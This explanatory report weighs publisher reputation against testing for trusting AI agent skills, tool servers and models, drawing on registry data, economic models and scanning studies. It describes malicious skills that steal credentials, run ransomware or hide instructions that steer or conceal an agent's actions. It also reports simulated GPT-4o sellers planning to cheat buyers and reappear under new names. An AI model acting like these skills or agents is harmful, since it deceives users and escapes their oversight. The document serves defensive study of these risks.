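# Trusting third-party AI components: publisher reputation compared with tested performance

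## How AI components are published and what can be known before installing one

Software developers rarely write all the code their programs run. They install code from public catalogues called registries, and in recent years they have begun to install language models and add-ons for AI agents the same way. Registries include npm for JavaScript packages, PyPI for Python packages, Hugging Face for models and ClawHub for agent skills. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by running commands, reading files and calling online services. A component is any third-party model, agent skill, tool server, plugin or software package that a system installs and runs. Its publisher is the account or organisation under whose name it appears.

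Most people who install a component have never met its publisher and will not read its code. They can judge it by who published it or by how it performs in tests. How much they can rely on either depends on what the component can access and what the registry has already checked.

### What a component can reach

Software packages are the oldest type of component. For example, programs use the Python package `requests` to fetch web pages. A package's code runs with the program's permissions, so it can read any user files that the program can. A model, such as OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper, is a file of numerical weights. Weights alone only turn an input into an output, but some model file formats can also hold code that runs when the model loads, and a model that controls an agent determines the agent's actions.

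A tool server connects an agent to an outside system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard introduced in November 2024. GitHub's MCP server, for instance, lets an agent read and open issues in a code repository. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such servers may run on the user's machine with the user's level of access.

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Li and colleagues give the example of a skill that extracts text and tables from PDF files. Its main file, SKILL.md, has a short header with a name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary English that direct the agent to run a Python script from the same folder. A skill's access depends on the agent. The same skill runs inside a sandbox (an isolated environment) on Anthropic's Claude API, but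 has the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, unless the user turns on its isolation modes. The header can list the tools that the skill may use, but the skill standard does not require agents to enforce the list.

Many skills also ask the user to complete a setup step first, such as pasting a command into a terminal or downloading a program. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, warns that users have learned to trust these steps, so attackers can easily disguise malicious instructions as setup.

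### From upload to installation

ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on users' own devices. OpenClaw had roughly 388,000 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) in August 2026, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). Suppose a developer wants to publish the PDF skill on ClawHub.

The developer signs in with a GitHub account. A user-written guide on ClawHub quotes an error message for accounts less than 14 days old, so the price of entry appears to be an account and a two-week wait. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, part of the project's documentation, ClawHub then checks that the developer may publish under the chosen owner name, and validates the skill's name, version, metadata and files. It rejects topic labels that would imply an endorsement, such as "verified" or "official". The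 release then waits, out of reach of search and installation, while automated security checks run on exactly the files that the developer uploaded. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out, ClawHub does not publish it. (Li and colleagues describe the major skill marketplaces as having no mandatory review. For ClawHub, that no longer matches the documentation.)

ClawScan, ClawHub's own auditing system, uses findings from two outside scanners, SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that the audit mainly checks whether a skill's name, summary, requested permissions and actual content fit what a user would reasonably expect. A skill that needs a password can pass if it discloses the need and the need suits its purpose. ClawScan reads the files but does not run them, according to ClawHub's *Skill Publish* (2026), the audit page of one listed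 skill.

A skill that clears the checks gets a public listing that shows its owner, versions, files, changelog, download and star counts, and scan results. The audit result includes a status for how the user should react (Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious) and a risk level for how much power the skill would have in normal use (Low, Medium or High). A skill that posts to the user's accounts may therefore be rated Medium risk without being suspect. OpenClaw cautions that even a Pass is not a guarantee.

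To install the PDF skill, the user enters a single command with the owner's name and the skill's name. OpenClaw records the source so that later updates come from the same listing. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, the publisher can add a new version but cannot alter an old one. Users can pin a skill so that OpenClaw's general update command skips it. They can also bypass the review by installing listings from Skills.sh, another marketplace, which OpenClaw labels "Not scanned by ClawHub", or by having OpenClaw copy a skill directly from a code repository or a local folder.

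Installing a skill is the last real decision many users make about it. Li and colleagues observe that one approval covers every later session and attaches to the skill's identity rather than to the contents the user approved. A changed version therefore inherits the old approval. Under ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety*, moderators can hide a listing or ban an account after complaints, but taking down a listing does not delete the copies already on users' machines.

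### What an installer can see about the publisher

Alongside the audit, OpenClaw advises users to check the owner, source, version, changelog, downloads and stars. These are trust signals, observable facts about a publisher or listing that people take as evidence of trustworthiness. Identity signals concern who published the component, record signals what that publisher released before, and popularity signals who else uses it. For *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) crawled all 65,175 ClawHub listings visible on 22 June 2026, so their data can show how much of each kind of signal was available to installers.

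| Kind of signal | Examples | Availability on ClawHub, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Account name, account age, affiliation | Owner details on 99.82% of listings |
| Record | Past releases, version history | More than one version on 41.32% of listings |
| Popularity | Downloads, stars, comments | Median of 515 downloads; neither stars nor comments on 77.86% of listings |

Nearly every AI component comes with some information about who published it, but that information is limited. An owner's name shows only that somebody controls an account, and Li and colleagues found no marketplace that ties publication to a verified identity. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared how three marketplaces authenticate publishers. ClawHub and SkillsDirectory rely on a GitHub login. Skills.sh has no authentication of its own. It adds a skill to its catalogue when someone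 downloads the skill using the marketplace's command-line tool with usage reporting switched on.

Publishers have short records on the registry because it is young. Xiong and Zhang found that 63.25% of the listings they saw in June dated from March and April of the same year. A publisher may have a longer history elsewhere, such as on GitHub, but the installer has to look for it.

The top tenth of listings accounted for 46.93% of all downloads, and only 1.72% of listings had any comments, so there is little sign that anyone else has examined a typical skill. Users can also star a skill without reading its files. OpenClaw uses downloads as a small factor and a tie-breaker in ClawHub's search ranking.

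### Capability tests and security tests

The other basis for trust is what the component does. A capability test checks whether the component does its advertised job. For example, a developer might run the PDF skill on fifty documents and compare the extracted tables with the originals. A security test checks what else the component does. It can be a scan, in which a person or program reads the contents, or a sandbox run, in which the tester runs the component in isolation and watches which files it opens and which servers it contacts.

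A component that passes a capability test may still fail a security test, because a capability test only compares the output with what the user asked for. A script that extracts every table correctly but also copies the user's passwords to a stranger's server would pass the capability test, no matter how many tables were checked. Li and colleagues cite a real case in which Cisco's AI Defense team found that the most popular community skill on a major marketplace stole credentials while doing its advertised job. They also describe a demonstration by researchers at Cato CTRL, a security group, in which a skill posing as a GIF converter downloaded and ran ransomware while returning harmless output to the agent. The agent could not detect this because, when it runs a script from a skill's folder, it normally receives the script's output without loading the code.

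A PDF skill with no hidden behaviour may still garble every table it extracts. None of the checks that OpenClaw documents for publishing a skill tests capability, so a Pass on ClawHub is not evidence that the skill works.

### Four ways a bad release arises

Bad releases reach users by four routes:

- A new hostile publisher opens an account in order to release something harmful, often under a name close to that of a popular component, as in the ClawHavoc campaign of February 2026.
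- A publisher builds trust with harmless releases and then abuses it, by sending a harmful update to people who already rely on the component.
- In an account takeover, an attacker uses stolen credentials to publish under a real publisher's name.
- An honest defect is a mistake by a well-meaning publisher, such as the 12 working credentials that Holzbauer and colleagues found inside published skills.

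The publisher's history differs in each case. A new hostile publisher has none, while one who plans to abuse trust has deliberately built a good one. An attacker with a stolen account uses the account owner's history, and a publisher who makes an honest mistake may have a long and genuine one. For testing, the important difference is between malice and error, because a malicious publisher has reason to hide harmful behaviour from a test, whereas a careless publisher does not know about the defect.

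### Registry size, base rates and likelihood ratios

The registries are too large to inspect in full. Xiong and Zhang counted 33,399 listings on ClawHub in March 2026, 65,175 in June and 68,096 in mid-July. Holzbauer and colleagues reported 86,800 skills on Skills.sh and 36,109 on SkillsDirectory on 9 March, and collected 238,180 distinct skills from the three marketplaces and GitHub. At ten minutes per skill, one full-time reviewer would need more than 11,000 hours, or about six years, to read ClawHub's July listings once, and updates would make much of that work obsolete before it was finished.

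Installers therefore have to work from partial evidence, which is easier to weigh if they know the base rate, the share of all components in a registry that are malicious or defective. Nobody knows this figure for agent skills. Holzbauer and colleagues report that the marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. They then compared a sample of 2,887 skills that two of their own tools had both flagged with the GitHub project around each one, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This is not a base rate, since the sample left out ClawHub and contained only flagged skills, and the researchers acknowledge that a careful attacker could build a convincing project as cover. Still, it suggests that the share of skills that are malicious is far below the share that scanners flag.

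The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a piece of evidence appears among bad components than among good ones. Xiong and Zhang's data allow a worked example. Two annotators judged 180 skills without seeing any scanner's output, and the researchers weighted the results to represent a pool of 276. One of ClawHub's scanners, which uses a language model, flagged 61.06% of the skills that in the annotators' judgement needed human review, and 18.72% of the others. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. ("Needs review" is a broader category than "malicious", so the ratio for outright malware could be higher or lower.)

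The two ideas combine by multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 1 skill in 100 is bad, and that the scanner's ratio holds for those skills. Among 10,000 skills, it would flag about 61 of the 100 bad ones and about 1,853 of the 9,900 good ones. A flag would raise the chance that a skill is bad from 1% to 3.2%, and a clean result would lower it to about 0.5%. Most flags would still be false alarms because so few skills are bad.

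Trust signals, like test results, can be expressed as likelihood ratios. If, hypothetically, 80% of malicious releases and 20% of harmless ones came from accounts less than a month old, a new account would have a likelihood ratio of 4, making it slightly stronger evidence of a malicious release than that scanner's flag.

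## The case for trusting the publisher

Someone who installs the PDF skill will probably keep using it as new versions come out, usually without approving it again. A test result applies only to the version tested. The publisher decides what goes into the next version, how quickly to fix reported flaws, and whether to keep maintaining the skill. Those who trust publishers argue that a publisher's past conduct is evidence of how it will make these decisions. They add that a publisher with a valuable reputation has a reason to decide well, because it would lose that reputation if it betrayed its users.

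Inspection also has limits, according to *ARMS* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025), which looks at maintainers, the people who run open-source projects and decide whether to accept code from strangers. Automated scanners typically compare code with databases of known vulnerabilities, so new ones often get through. Human reviewers tend to favour contributors they already know, and thorough review becomes impractical as a project grows. When a coding agent proposes a change, the maintainer may see only the finished patch and not the steps that led to it.

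Kalu and colleagues would use tests to judge ordinary function and reputation to judge properties such as security, which tests cannot yet settle at a reasonable cost. On that view, a capability test can show whether the PDF skill extracts tables, while the publisher's record helps users judge what else the skill might do. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, makes the more general point that if buyers could see every attribute of a product before paying, they would inspect it and have no use for the seller's past.

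### When honesty pays

The economists Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the value of a good reputation will make a seller keep a promise that no court enforces. They assumed that sellers care only about wealth, that buyers know who each seller is, and that every buyer finds out when a seller cheats one of them. Even then, a seller that earns just enough to cover costs will cheat, because it loses no profit when customers leave. A seller stays honest only if it expects a steady income above cost with a present value greater than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler also quote an earlier version of the idea from Adam Smith, who remarked that goldsmiths earn more than equally skilled workers because customers trust them with precious metals.

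The condition is easy to derive in a simple case. Suppose a good name earns its publisher r per period. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, converts next period's income into today's value, so with δ = 0.98, an income of 1 next period is worth 0.98 now. A publisher who betrays users gains G once, on top of the current period's income, but everyone then abandons the name and it earns nothing more.

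value of staying honest = r + δr + δ²r + … = r/(1 − δ)

value of betrayal = r + G

Honesty pays at least as well as betrayal when

G ≤ δr/(1 − δ)

With r = 1 and δ = 0.98, the right-hand side is 49, so betrayal pays only if it brings in more than 49 times what the publisher's reputation earns in a period. This threshold depends heavily on the publisher's patience and falls to 9 at δ = 0.90.

Carelessness fits this condition better than theft does. In Klein and Leffler's model, cheating means selling cheap goods at the price of good ones, just as a publisher might skip a security review to save time. Skipping one review saves little, so a publisher with 49 to lose should not risk it if users are likely to find out.

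Shapiro calculated how much extra income the seller needs. If a good product costs c to make, the worst saleable version costs c₀, and the interest rate per period is i, then the price that keeps a seller honest is

p = c + i(c − c₀)

For a product that costs 10 to make well and 4 to make badly, at an interest rate of 5%, the price is 10.30. The premium of 0.30 is large enough to deter cheating only because buyers notice poor quality after one period. If buyers have a one-in-ten chance of noticing poor quality each period, the premium under Shapiro's formula is 3.00.

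Slow detection is a serious problem for components because a skill that copies passwords can keep working normally for months. Suppose a malicious release gains G per period until users discover it twelve periods later. With r = 1 and δ = 0.98, betrayal is profitable once G exceeds about 3.6, compared with 49 if users discovered it immediately.

A company that puts one name on many products has more at stake in each of them. Installers rely on this when they trust a new plugin because a well-known firm released it. But Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, extends Klein and Leffler's model and shows that a seller can use a reputation earned on one product to vouch for another only if it has a monopoly on at least one product. The model therefore gives installers more reason to trust a plugin from a dominant company than one from any of many interchangeable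 publishers.

### Publishers with little to lose

Many publishers give their components away and earn little from their reputations. If r is 0.1, the limit on G falls from 49 to 4.9, so a modest bribe could be enough. Job offers and the respect of other developers might count towards r, although they are hard to quantify.

Klein and Leffler assume that sellers place no value on honesty for its own sake, but that is surely false of many volunteers. A volunteer who has fixed bugs promptly for ten years may be very trustworthy without having any income to protect. The record is then useful as evidence of character, and how much the volunteer stands to lose matters little. The arguments from character and from potential loss often appear together, but either can hold without the other. Evidence of character is useful only to the extent that the record can distinguish honest people from patient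 attackers, whereas a large enough potential loss would deter both.

Some attackers want something other than income, such as access to one company's systems, and don't care if their reputation is ruined. They may have built that reputation to carry out the attack, as the contributor who put a backdoor into the compression tool XZ Utils appears to have done. Attackers who publish with stolen credentials don't risk their own reputation at all, because the damage falls on the account's real owner.

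A publisher can also gain more by cheating than the sellers in the economists' examples. Klein and Leffler rule out theft, so the worst their seller can do is take the buyer's money and deliver inferior goods. A malicious component can steal passwords or files worth far more than its price.

The condition also assumes that the income would otherwise continue forever, so it overstates what a publisher who is about to quit has to lose. A publisher with only five more periods of income ahead has 4.7 to lose instead of 49. Human sellers do seem to behave worse when they have less to lose. A study of eBay by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, cited in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), found that negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site.

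### Cheap new names and the cost to newcomers

Klein and Leffler mention in a footnote that a seller who loses all customers cannot start again in the same industry under a new name. Registries don't guarantee this. On ClawHub, taking a new name appears to require little more than the two-week wait. If installers trusted new accounts as much as old ones, a publisher could betray them, open another account and go on earning r. The publisher would lose nothing, so any gain would make betrayal worthwhile. In *Tempting the Agent* (2026), Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli credit this insight to earlier economists, including Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001).

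Installers can restore the deterrent by treating newcomers worse. Suppose a new account earns nothing for its first ten periods. A publisher who betrays users and starts again then loses ten periods of income, worth about 9 at the time of the betrayal, so honesty is more profitable for any G up to 9. However, installers cannot tell a returning cheat from an honest beginner, so the beginner must also go ten periods without income. Shortening the wait would help beginners, but it would reduce the cost of cheating by the same amount.

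Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) reaches the same conclusion through prices. New sellers must at first accept the price of the lowest-quality goods, however good their own products are. If they could charge more, dishonest sellers could profit by entering the market, selling the worst goods for one period and leaving. Honest entrants therefore lose money at the start and recover it later through the premium their reputation earns, which Shapiro describes as compensation for that initial investment.

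New publishers of free components can't charge less to attract users, so their penalty takes other forms, such as fewer installations, closer review or a waiting period. An honest volunteer may never make up for this disadvantage. ClawHub's two-week wait is a mild penalty, and an attacker can avoid most of it by opening the next account in advance. Registries could be more lenient with newcomers if they checked publishers' identities, because a banned publisher could not easily return, but Li and colleagues found no skill marketplace that requires identity verification.

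A good name is also an asset that its owner may sell. With r = 1 and δ = 0.98, an honest buyer who expects to earn the same income should pay up to 50 for it, counting income from the current period. An attacker who expects to gain 60 from one malicious release would outbid that buyer. A volunteer whose name earns 0.1 per period should be willing to sell for anything above 5, unless they care what happens to their users.

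The sale of a publisher's name can do some good. A publisher who hopes to sell the name on retirement has a reason to protect its reputation until the last day, which reduces the risk of misconduct by publishers who are about to quit. A new owner may also maintain a component that would otherwise be neglected. But the name's record reflects the seller's conduct, and installers who don't know about the sale will judge the buyer by it.

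### Temptation in markets for AI agents

Gatta and colleagues ask what happens when AI agents that sell services and receive payments over blockchains can abandon their identities. One proposed standard, ERC-8004, gives each agent a permanent public identifier that clients can attach feedback to, but does not link the identifier to a verified person or company.

Their model splits an agent's reputation into two numbers, each from 0 to 1. F is the agent's average score, and M measures how much evidence supports that score. Together they determine how much business clients give the agent. In the numerical examples, that amount is the square root of F × M, so an agent with a perfect score but an M of 0.01 gets only a tenth of the maximum.

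In each period the agent chooses between two actions:

- It can work honestly and earn a fee, which is a share f of the business it handles. It then also decides how much effort to put into quality, which costs something now and improves F later.
- It can steal a share θ of the business in place of the fee. Its reputation then collapses, and it starts the next period from a much worse position.

A better reputation is always worth more to the agent, but it does not always make the agent safer, because clients entrust more business to a reputable agent and so give it more to steal. Gatta and colleagues obtain a simple rule for the case in which reputations change very slowly and the agent has posted no deposit. The temptation to cheat grows with reputation when

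θ > f/(1 − δ)

The left side is what the agent can steal from each unit of business, and the right side is the value of all the fees it could earn by handling that unit honestly in every period. With the paper's baseline values of θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06, the right side is 0.6 at δ = 0.90, so a better reputation increases the temptation to steal. At δ = 0.95 the right side is 1.2, so a better reputation reduces it. The rule gives only the direction of change, so an agent may still prefer honesty while its temptation is growing.

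When the possible gain from betraying users grows with their number, a popular publisher has both more to lose and more to gain from a betrayal than an obscure one. Download counts alone therefore do not show which publisher has the stronger reason to stay honest.

Gatta and colleagues also compared two consequences of cheating: the agent either had to start again with F and M both at 0.01 or kept its old identity with a lower score. Forced restarts generally left fewer situations in which cheating was the agent's best choice. This is consistent with the concern that new names are too easy to get. The deterrent is again the penalty on newcomers, since a restart is a punishment in the model only because a new agent attracts just 1% of the maximum business.

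Another remedy is for the platform to hold a deposit from the agent, in proportion to the business the agent handles, and confiscate it after misconduct. In one example with δ = 0.90, raising the deposit in steps from zero to 30% of the business eventually removed every situation in which cheating was the best choice. But deposits tie up money that honest agents could use elsewhere, and in the model this makes it optimal for them to put less effort into quality. Effort also falls as the average score rises, because an agent with a nearly perfect score gains little from improving it.

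These results are theoretical and use no data from any real market. The model replaces individual ratings with their expected effect and leaves out fake reviews. The simple rule about temptation becomes less reliable when reputations change quickly.

Lei and colleagues tested similar ideas in a simulated online shop where GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played both buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality item and $6 by passing off a poor one as good. When ratings were the only safeguard, the researchers questioned sellers before they acted and found that all of them intended to cheat before leaving the market. They also found an intention to return under a new identity in 63% of cases. The researchers then let sellers back their claims with an $8 deposit. If a buyer's complaint succeeded, the buyer received the deposit minus a $1 fee. Counterfeit sales fell from an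 average of 45.8 per run to 14.0.

That experiment had only five runs per condition, and the researchers set the prices so that cheating would be profitable. The amount of cheating also varied a lot with the setting. In further runs, where sellers could exchange messages and faced financial pressure, counterfeit sales with ratings alone averaged only 7 to 10. The simulation shows that language-model agents can find the weaknesses the theory predicts, but not how often agents in real markets would exploit them.

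### Scoring a record

Anyone who wants to rely on reputation also needs a way to measure it. Kalu and colleagues propose an Actor Reputation Metric System (ARMS), which would combine seven signals to score the security record of people and coding agents who offer code to open-source projects. ARMS is meant for maintainers choosing contributors, but someone choosing a component could ask much the same questions about its publisher.

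| Signal | What ARMS would measure |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in contributed code | How severe they are and how long the contributor takes to fix them |
| Vulnerable dependencies | How many the contributor's projects use, how severe the flaws are and how long they remain |
| Security scanning | Whether projects use scanning tools and respond to alerts |
| Integrity guarantees | How many projects use protections such as code signing |
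| Branch protection | Whether projects block unauthorised changes to important branches |
| Security policies | Whether outsiders can report vulnerabilities privately |
| Automated workflows | How many projects run security checks automatically |

The first two signals concern the contributor's own conduct. The other five describe how a project is set up, so ARMS would count them only if the contributor controls those settings. Account age, the usual sign of an established publisher, is not one of the seven signals and only adjusts the final score.

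To calculate that score, ARMS would first rate each signal from 0 to 1, giving more weight to work on widely used packages. It would then add the seven ratings, each multiplied by a weight α:

score = α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + … + α₇S₇

It would then adjust the total for the contributor's time in the community and connections to other developers, and compare the result with scores across the ecosystem. Kalu and colleagues offer this as one possible design. They don't specify the weights, but suggest making them equal, having experts choose them or learning them from past incidents.

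ARMS would advise the maintainer. It might recommend review by two people for a low score on an important project, and faster handling under the usual rules for a high score. It would treat missing information as unknown, not as a bad sign, and would recommend extra checks for newcomers instead of rejection. This reduces the penalty for newcomers but doesn't remove it, because the adjustment for time in the community still lowers the scores of new accounts.

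It can also be unclear whose reputation an AI agent's score describes. Kalu and colleagues distinguish the model family, the exact version, the software built around the model and the person or organisation that operates it. Without these distinctions, a careful operator could take the blame for someone else's faulty software, or a model could keep a good score after an update changed its behaviour.

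ARMS leaves impersonation out of scope, because a stolen account breaks the link between a contributor's record and the person using the account. The proposal is less clear about contributors who build trust over time in order to abuse it. Kalu and colleagues list them among the threats that ARMS should address, but later write that no reputation system is effective against them. They also write that the ARMS signals do not capture intent, which makes the signals better suited to finding careless contributors than hostile ones.

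*ARMS* is a vision paper that proposes evaluations but reports no results. One planned study would compare earlier signals from projects that suffered known attacks, such as the npm packages event-stream and ua-parser-js, with those from similar projects that had no known incident. Another would survey contributors on whether they would take part less if a system tracked and scored their work. Kalu and colleagues expect that some would, so they recommend using ARMS only for important, security-sensitive projects such as the Linux kernel.

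## The case for trusting tested performance

An agent that uses a PDF skill will follow the instructions and run the scripts in the skill's folder, whoever published it. People who trust tests therefore want evidence about that folder. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, argues that a skill is untrusted code until someone has verified it, even if it has a valid signature and comes from a familiar registry. The signature shows that a particular signer endorsed the files at some point, but not that the files do what their description claims.

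Testing can also remove the disadvantage honest newcomers face when installers rely on reputation. A tester can run the same checks on a beginner's first skill as on a famous company's, and other people can repeat those checks to look for mistakes. A test that would catch malware in a stranger's upload should also catch it when an attacker uploads it from a reputable publisher's stolen account.

In *SkillTester*, Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) accept that popularity and similar signals help people discover skills, but do not consider them reliable for estimating usefulness or risk. Their testing procedure treats badges, popularity and a skill's own safety statements as claims to check.

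The main argument for relying on the publisher was that a test result does not cover the next version. Metere answers that a changed skill is a new skill and needs to be verified again. Whether that is practical depends on what a sound test involves.

### Fixing the version and testing the job

The tester first records exactly which files are being tested by computing their cryptographic hash, a short string derived from the contents. Changing a single character in the files produces a different hash. If the tester publishes the PDF skill's hash with the result, installers can compute the hash of their own copy and compare the two. This check matters most for skills that users copy from a code repository, where the files can change while the name stays the same.

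The hash covers only what is in the folder. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, found that 99% of the skill listings that declared outside dependencies, such as software packages, left at least one without a fixed version (2,830 of 2,871). If the PDF skill downloads the latest release of a table-reading library during setup, the tester must fix that version too, or the user may run code that nobody tested.

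The tester next checks capability by giving the agent the same fifty documents with and without the skill, since a good model may extract the tables unaided. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han and Zhang (2026) made this comparison for 98 public software-engineering skills, each paired with a real code repository frozen at one point in its history. They used four combinations of agent and model, which gave 3,920 paired runs. According to *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026), the gains in this benchmark were limited, and some skills made results worse when their advice conflicted with the project. Han and Zhang conclude that a skill's usefulness depends on the configuration, so the tester should use the same agent and model as the eventual user.

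### Running the skill in a sandbox

The tester then runs the skill in isolation and records what happens. In *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) logged the agent's tool calls, network traffic, file operations, program launches and any access to credentials. They sent ordinary requests that used each skill's advertised functions, and hostile ones meant to provoke misuse. They called a skill malicious only if the log contained concrete evidence that it had caused harm. However, their agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, and a newer agent might follow the same instructions differently.

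An agent opens files and launches programs even without a skill, so the tester also needs a control run without the skill. Pandey and colleagues ran controls for a small part of their sample. In every control run, the agent used shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and read environment variables (settings that often contain passwords), so neither action could count against the skill.

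A single test run also executes only some of a skill's code. Half of the listings in the study could run shell commands, judging from their files, but the researchers saw only about one in twelve do so. They also found a family of skills with a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration. No other file in those skills mentions the script, so the sandboxed agent never ran it. Testers therefore have to read a skill's files as well as run the skill.

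### Comparing declared and actual capabilities

The tester can now compare what the skill does with what its publisher disclosed. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* describes such a comparison for 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry. Unit 42 is the threat-research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI systems. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the full account.

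The researchers defined 29 capabilities, such as reading files in the user's home folder or sending data to a website. For each skill, they used conventional code analysis and a language model to list the capabilities that its description and metadata declare (D) and those that its code and instructions appear to use (A).

undeclared capabilities = those in A but not in D

unused declarations = those in D but not in A

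Suppose the PDF skill declares that it reads and writes files, but its script reads files and sends data over the network. Its network access is then undeclared, and its declaration that it writes files is unused. The undeclared capability is more worrying, because the user never had a chance to object to it. Unused declarations are mostly leftovers from templates.

One real skill for editing presentations declared only that it accessed files. A line in its code opened a connection every 30 seconds through which an outsider could run commands on the user's machine. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each judged the skill safe, but comparing its declared capabilities with its code exposed the problem, because the line decoded and executed hidden code and the skill had declared neither capability. Someone has since removed the line from the skill's repository, so a tester examining today's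 copy would not find it, but users with the old copy would still be at risk.

Wu and colleagues found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of skills, or 91.0% on a fuller count. Mismatches are so common that finding one reveals little about whether a skill is malicious. If malicious skills are rare, about 80% of harmless skills must have a mismatch too. Even if every malicious skill had one, a mismatch would be only about 1.25 times as likely in a malicious skill as in a harmless one (1/0.8).

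The kind of mismatch is more informative. The researchers used fixed rules and a language model to sort 163,754 mismatches by apparent cause and attributed 81.1% to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. The hostile share was 10% for undeclared file access but 96% for undeclared instructions meant to control the agent or conceal what it does. About 5.0% of skills had a combination that resembled a multi-step attack, such as reading a password and then sending it elsewhere.

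These figures for intent are much less reliable than the figures for capabilities. Two people checked 150 mismatches without seeing the classifier's labels, but they judged only whether the evidence showed the claimed capability. Both reached a definite answer on 122, and between 88% and 98% of those were confirmed. Nobody checked the intent labels in the same way. The method also analyzes skills without running them and ignores where data goes, so it can't distinguish a skill that contacts its own service from one that contacts an attacker.

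Pandey and colleagues made a narrower comparison, checking the tools listed in a skill's header against the skill's files. The header can list tools that the agent may use without asking the user each time, but only 770 of the 6,061 listings with readable headers had such a list. Of those lists, 457 (59%) understated what the skill could do, and 166 (22%) matched. On ClawHub, 88% of the lists understated what the skill could do, compared with 31% on skillsmp, the other marketplace in the study.

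An understated list misleads a reviewer, but the agent still asks permission to use the tools it omits. An overstated list switches off permission requests for tools that the skill doesn't need, and 304 of the 770 lists did this. The format also has no way to list access to passwords. A tester therefore has to work out a skill's capabilities from its files and behaviour rather than from the publisher's list.

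The last step is to repeat the procedure for every update. The installer should keep the tested version until someone has tested the new one. This also protects users if an attacker steals the publisher's account, provided the test detects the harm, because the attacker's version has to pass before anyone installs it. Pandey and colleagues suggest that an independent assessor could sign a profile of a skill's capabilities and tie it to the exact version inspected, though they have not built this system.

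### Scoring usefulness and security

SkillTester combines much of this procedure in a public service that gives each skill one score for usefulness and another for security. For usefulness, the agent attempts each task once with the skill and once without it. If both attempts succeed, the score depends on the resources they used:

efficiency = 50 − 25 × log₂(cost with the skill ÷ cost without it)

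SkillTester calculates this separately for elapsed time and for tokens, the units of text a model processes. It limits each result to between 0 and 100 and averages the two, then raises results below 50 so that a successful task never scores less than 20. The table applies the rule to several outcomes, leaving out a tiny correction that prevents division by zero.

| Outcome of a task | Score |
|---|---|
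| The agent never uses the skill, or fails with it | 0 |
| The agent succeeds only with the skill | 100 |
| Both attempts succeed at equal cost | 50 |
| Both succeed, and the skill halves the tokens but not the time | 62.5 |
| Both succeed, and the skill doubles the tokens and the time | 35 |

The usefulness score is the average over all tasks. A PDF skill that extracts every table perfectly would score only 50 if the agent could do the same work at the same cost without it.

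The security score comes from three groups of separate probes, which check whether the skill leads to unsafe actions, exceeds its intended permissions or mishandles sensitive data. SkillTester averages the groups' pass rates and labels a score of 100 as Pass, 80 to just under 100 as Caution, and anything lower as Risky.

SkillTester's average can hide a serious failure because it does not weight failures by severity. With ten probes in each group, a skill that failed a single probe by leaking a live password would score 96.7 and be labeled Caution, and so would a skill that failed one trivial probe. Anyone installing a skill should therefore read the individual failures.

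Wang and colleagues illustrate the scores with a hypothetical skill and give no results for real ones, so their report does not show how well the scores predict later problems. Running each task only once also lets luck affect the scores, since an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

### How much a clean result proves

A tester who finds no failures can still put a number on the remaining doubt. Suppose a component fails in a share p of its uses. The chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives

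(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A tester who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n clean trials would happen less than 5% of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

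If the PDF skill handles fifty documents without error, its failure rate could still be as high as 6%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free trials. The trials must also be independent, because fifty copies of the same invoice amount to little more than one trial. And they must resemble the user's own work, because success on invoices is little evidence of success on scanned tax forms.

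Pandey and colleagues, for example, scanned 6,309 listings by 2,392 publishers between 28 July and 25 August 2026, 3,947 of them from skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub. A language model read all the files in each listing, and an agent ran all but three of the listings in a sandbox. A model from a different company then assessed the records of most of these runs. The scanner classified 338 listings (5.4%) as suspicious or malicious and the rest as benign.

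To estimate how many threats the scanner had missed, reviewers read every file in a random sample of 140 of the 5,971 benign listings. They found no threats, so the share of missed threats among the benign listings was below about 2.1% (3/140) with 95% confidence. That is reassuring for a user choosing one benign listing, but less so for the marketplaces, where up to about 125 threats could remain, a large number compared with the 338 that the scanner flagged.

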